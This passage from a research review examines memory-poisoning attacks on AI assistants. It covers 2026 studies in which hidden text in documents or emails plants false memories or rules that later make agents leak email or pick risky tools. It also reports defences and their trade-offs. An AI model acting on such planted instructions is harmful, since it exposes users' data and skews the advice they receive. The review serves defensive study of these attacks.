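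Microsoft's findings are good evidence that companies are trying to plant memories, but much weaker evidence that they succeed, because Microsoft counted prompts in links rather than memories stored in people's accounts. It gave security teams a way to search for employees who had clicked the links, but did not publish the number of clicks. Its demonstration of a stored recommendation used a fictional website, and its story of an executive who commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice was hypothetical. Microsoft acknowledged that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

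The links resemble the ones Tenable reported to OpenAI in 2025. If OpenAI's protections against automatic submission work as intended, a ChatGPT user who clicks such a button can now read the prompt before sending it. Many people would probably send it anyway, since it begins by asking for the summary they wanted. To find out how often the technique works, someone would have to count the notes that assistants saved after such clicks, then ask for the same recommendations with and without those notes.

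## Controlled experiments on stored instructions

A stored instruction affects a later conversation only if the assistant writes it to memory, the software adds it to that conversation's context, and the model acts on it. The attacks on the live product showed that this sequence could work at least once. In 2026 several groups built test systems in which they could repeat each stage many times and count the successes.

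### Writing, recall and action

Suppose a web page gets an assistant to save a note that the user always flies with a particular airline. If the user next asks about baking bread, a system that selects relevant notes will probably leave this one out. If the user asks about flights, the note will be in the model's context, but the model may still compare several airlines. So a stored note may never enter a later context, or may enter it without changing the answer. A model that rarely stores planted notes may also follow one reliably once it is in the context.

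The overall success rate is a product of three rates, each measured among the cases that passed the stage before:

P(affected) = P(written) × P(recalled, if written) × P(acted on, if recalled)

In an example with invented numbers, an attack has a 0.5 probability of getting its note stored in memory, and a stored note has a 0.3 probability of being recalled and acted on in each later conversation. Over 20 conversations, the expected number affected is 0.5 × 20 × 0.3 = 3, and the chance that at least one is affected is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7²⁰), or about 0.50. An attack without memory that works half the time and reaches only one conversation has about the same chance of affecting the user, but it affects an average of 0.5 conversations, one sixth as many.

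The 0.50 for the stored note assumes that, once in memory, the note affects each conversation independently, but real conversations are more alike than that. In the extreme case, a stored note affects all 20 conversations with probability 0.3 and otherwise affects none. The expected number of affected conversations is still 3, but the chance of at least one falls to 0.15.

### How often planted notes get written

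Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of writing to memory in *Hidden in Memory*. They added attack text to ordinary documents, such as news articles, court filings and computer code, and had a simulated user ask a normal question about each one. The attack succeeded if the assistant stored a particular false memory about the user. In 500 cases the memory was a preference, belief or personal detail, such as a favourite soft drink or a large debt. In another 200 it was meant to change what an AI agent would later do, for instance by making it leave a safety clause out of job offers.

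When the model controlled its own memory tool, as in ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of the 500 cases and 91.5% of the 200 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 64.2% and 6.5%. These rates depend heavily on the attack text, which the researchers had tuned with an automated search on other models. A simpler attack from earlier work succeeded against GPT-5.5 in only 4.2% of the 500 cases, so a low score against a simple attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

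The rates also depend on the software around the model. When a separate program decided what to remember, GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%, probably because the attack had to get past two systems. The rates also fell when the researchers ran GPT-5.5 in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried some attacks on the real ChatGPT website, where GPT-5.4 stored the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases. They had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so the result is good evidence that such attacks carry over to the product, but it doesn't show how often a new one would succeed. They checked only whether the model stored the memory.

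In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to use outside content to get two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to overwrite the text files that hold their standing instructions. This seems to conflict with the high rates above, but both results could be right. The researchers suspect that the agents treat memory files as more privileged than other files, and saving a fact about a user is a more routine act than rewriting one's own instructions. The study was also an early exploration that gave no success rates and didn't include an automated search for better attacks.

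Counting saves can also mislead. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested a simulated office agent whose user asked it to look up company compliance rules and save them. One document was a fake rule requiring outgoing email to be copied to an outside address. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, used the save tool in 8 of 10 runs but never stored the address. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the address in 1 of 10 runs, inside a security warning. Because the user had asked the agent to save rules, the experiment is weaker evidence about hidden text that causes a save the user didn't request.

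### When a stored note comes back

ChatGPT's original saved memory recalled every note automatically, but other systems recall only selected notes. Pulipaka and colleagues tested one in which a separate model chose the relevant notes. It recalled the false memory in at least 90% of conversations on a related subject and fewer than 20% of those on an unrelated one. A cruder system, which always fetched a fixed number of the most similar notes, recalled the action-related memories even in unrelated agent tasks, 98% to 99% of the time.

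A stored note can also still work many conversations later. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated email assistant with a single malicious email. The resulting note was meant to stay inactive until the user mentioned a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and then make the assistant send the user's message to the attacker. With a memory list modelled on ChatGPT's, the attack still worked after 100 harmless conversations 85% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% of the time on GPT-5-mini.

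The same benchmark offers evidence on whether OpenAI's rewriting of memories, introduced in June 2026, would neutralize a stored instruction. One of the four memory designs, Mem0, uses a model to condense conversations into short facts and reconcile them with older ones. Attacks tuned for the system still succeeded 80% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% on GPT-5-mini. When Das and colleagues tried the GPT-5-mini attacks unchanged on GPT-5, none worked with Mem0. Rewriting may therefore stop stored instructions but be much less effective against those adapted to it.

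### From recall to action

The table gives writing and action rates from *Hidden in Memory*. The action rates cover only conversations that were related to the note and in which the model had the note in its context.

| Model | Beliefs and preferences: written | Acted on | Agent tasks: written | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
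| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

The study's headline range of 60% to 89% is the last column. It isn't the chance that a poisoned document ends in a harmful action. For unrelated agent tasks the action rate was 6% to 17%, and for unrelated conversations 0% to 6%. Combining all three stages, with a separate memory manager choosing what to recall, gave success rates of 41.0% to 73.9% in related conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% in related agent tasks. The low figure is presumably Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often obeyed such notes but rarely stored them. (Another language model judged whether each answer reflected the note. It agreed with human judges 97.5% of the time on agent tasks and less closely on conversations.)

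A stored note that has no effect in one task can still work in another. In Leong's experiment, the agent saved the fake rule and went through two unrelated sessions, and the user then asked it to draft a project status email. GPT-5.4 had stored the attacker's address in all 40 runs but sent no email in any of them, since the user had asked only for a draft and supplied no project news. When a follow-up supplied the news and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs. The experiment can't show which of these two changes mattered, but it does show that the earlier result can't be taken as evidence that the model resisted the rule.

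In an earlier version of the same paper, a bug caused the memory tool to save a label instead of the rule, so models appeared to store the instruction without acting on it. GPT-5.1 sent email to the attacker in all 10 runs once the bug was fixed, and in none when it was reintroduced the same day. Leong withdrew the old figures and retested all 29 models. Seven leaked email in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven more did so less often.

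The note's content also seemed to matter. Two other models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, had leaked nothing when asked for a draft but leaked in some follow-up runs. They leaked in 11 of the 17 runs where memory held a plain instruction to forward email, and in none of the 23 where it held a warning, a request to verify the rule, or no record of the address. This correlation may not be causal, since a model cautious enough to store a warning may be cautious in other ways.

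*From Storage to Steering* (2026) provides the cleanest evidence that the note itself causes the change. Xu, Zhu and colleagues stored rules telling an agent which tools to prefer, cleared the chat history, and gave it ordinary tasks. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool named in the rule in over 90% of trials. They never chose it when the stored note was harmless or absent. Rules about the order in which to use tools worked in 53% to 69% of trials.

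A stored jailbreak, however, has to overcome a refusal, while a stored preference for one tool over another usually doesn't. The best indication of how much this matters comes from *Bad Memory*, in which Gadgil and colleagues wrote harmful rules directly into the agents' memory files and ran each test ten times. GPT-5.5 never followed a rule to expose the user's private login key, but it followed one to install an outdated software package with known security flaws in 8 runs and one to recommend a particular credit card in all 10. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the package rule in 9 runs and never followed the other two. The comparison between rules is inexact because they were in different files, but models seem better at rejecting a stored instruction when its harm is obvious. Success rates for false preferences may therefore overstate how well a stored jailbreak would work.

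### The nearest test of a jailbreak

Park, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks in *Persona Attack*, but they use "memory" to mean the earlier part of a single conversation. They didn't test whether anything carried over to a new one.

GPT-4o was asked 60 harmful questions. It failed to refuse 95% of them when the jailbreak was built up over several messages, compared with about 75% when it was sent in one message. On a stricter count, which also required the model to follow all the jailbreak's instructions, the figures were 88% and 63%. On a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, building up the jailbreak raised the share from 20% to 35% with one way of carrying the conversation forward and lowered it to 5% with another.

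So instructions that a model has already accepted can weaken its later refusals, at least in an older model. Saving them to ChatGPT's memory may not have the same effect, because saved notes arrive together, without the exchanges in which the model first went along with them. In that way they are more like the single message than the gradual build-up.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

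Leong compared six defences on nine open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), chosen because they stored the fake rule and acted on it in early tests. The table covers the seven models whose results held up in later checks, with 40 attacks per model for each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.6% |
| Minimiser | Trims irrelevant parts of the user's request | 100% |
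| Sanitiser | Scans the user's request for attacks | 100% |
| Document sanitiser | Scans retrieved documents with a small classifier | 100% |
| Document judge | Has a small language model check retrieved documents | 100% |
| Prompt hardening | Adds security rules to the system prompt | 100% |
| Memory sandbox | Removes the tool for recalling a note's contents | 0% |

The filters on the user's request failed because the attack was in a document they didn't check. The document filters did check it, but misclassified it as a real compliance memo. That was a weakness of those particular filters, because three much stronger models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each flagged the memo in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. However, Leong tested them on only one memo, and not as part of a working agent.

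Removing recall worked, but some models could still reach the instruction another way. Mistral Large 3, tested separately, looked up the original document again and leaked email in 39 of 40 runs. It is also unclear how much the defence impairs normal use, because the harmless task used to measure this didn't require memory. In ChatGPT, where software inserts the notes, the closest equivalent is to switch memory off, which protects the user but removes the whole feature.

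Rules in the system prompt did better at the writing stage. In *Hidden in Memory*, telling GPT-5.5 not to save memories from outside documents barely helped, and the model still stored false memories in 94.6% of the 500 cases. A version of the rules refined by automated search cut this to 1.2%. But when Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the attack against the new rules, the rate rose to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6. The rules seemed to interfere little with normal use, since the models still saved things when users asked them directly, but that check doesn't cover users who want ChatGPT to remember part of a document.

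*Trojan Hippo Bench* measures costs more fully, across seven kinds of task that people might give an email assistant. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the ChatGPT-like list, the undefended assistant completed 74% of tasks on average, and 85% of attacks succeeded. Three defences applied to that list:

- Blocking all memory writes once the assistant had read email cut attacks to 0% and task completion to 54%. The assistant could no longer remember anything useful from a session involving the inbox. This resembles the barrier that OpenAI placed between connected apps and memory.
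- Blocking outgoing email once the assistant had read the inbox, or had recalled a note written after doing so, also cut attacks to 0%, with completion at 51%. Das and colleagues prove that this stops the attack, provided the software never loses track of which notes came from untrusted material. The user can't ask the assistant to read an email and send a reply.
- Cutting each note to 80 characters left attacks at 85% and still reduced completion to 59%.

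The averages don't show how unevenly blocking outgoing email affects users. Someone who uses the assistant only to search old email would hardly notice the block, but someone who delegates replies would lose the assistant's main function. The block also would not stop a stored jailbreak, because the harmful result is an answer on the user's own screen.

### Notes that outlast the model that saved them

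A model that refuses a stored instruction may still leave it in memory. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the planted credit card rule, ignored it and suggested that the user delete it, but in repeated sessions the rule was still in the file at the end 9 times out of 10. It also left the rule about the login key in place every time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the login key rule in 8 of 10 single-session tests. Gadgil and colleagues point out that a user who runs low on their allowance may switch to a weaker model in the middle of a project, and that model would then read the same stored rule.

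This danger is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated. Gadgil and colleagues didn't test the switch experimentally. Leong earlier tested one model writing to a memory that another read, but did so before fixing the bug and no longer treats the results as showing transfer.

An upgrade, like a downgrade, could make a model follow a stored instruction more often. With the fake email rule in memory, GPT-5 leaked email in 1 of 10 runs, and its successor, GPT-5.1, did so in all 10. ChatGPT users keep their memories when OpenAI replaces the model, so a note that did nothing for months could presumably start working after an update, and one that had worked could stop.

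### How far the results apply to ChatGPT

These studies used false preferences, invented compliance rules and simulated email, which are safer to test and easier to score than jailbreaks. None of them saved a jailbreak in one conversation and then counted forbidden answers in later ones. The tests are close to the real threat from a stranger attacking someone else's account, who might want to plant a false preference or a forwarding rule.

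These experiments are less relevant to people who jailbreak their own accounts, as Pliny did. Those users openly ask for the note to be saved, so how often hidden instructions get saved doesn't matter in their case. The high rates in the 2026 experiments don't show whether ChatGPT would save a jailbreak intact or comply with it later.

The test systems also differ from the product. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed some of the commercial setups from leaked or inferred prompts, and did not systematically test whether users who review, correct or delete their memories would catch the false ones. The newest OpenAI models in the studies belong to the GPT-5.6 family, not GPT-6. No study measured how often ChatGPT recalls or acts on stored instructions with its redesigned memory, so the current rates could be higher or lower than those reported.
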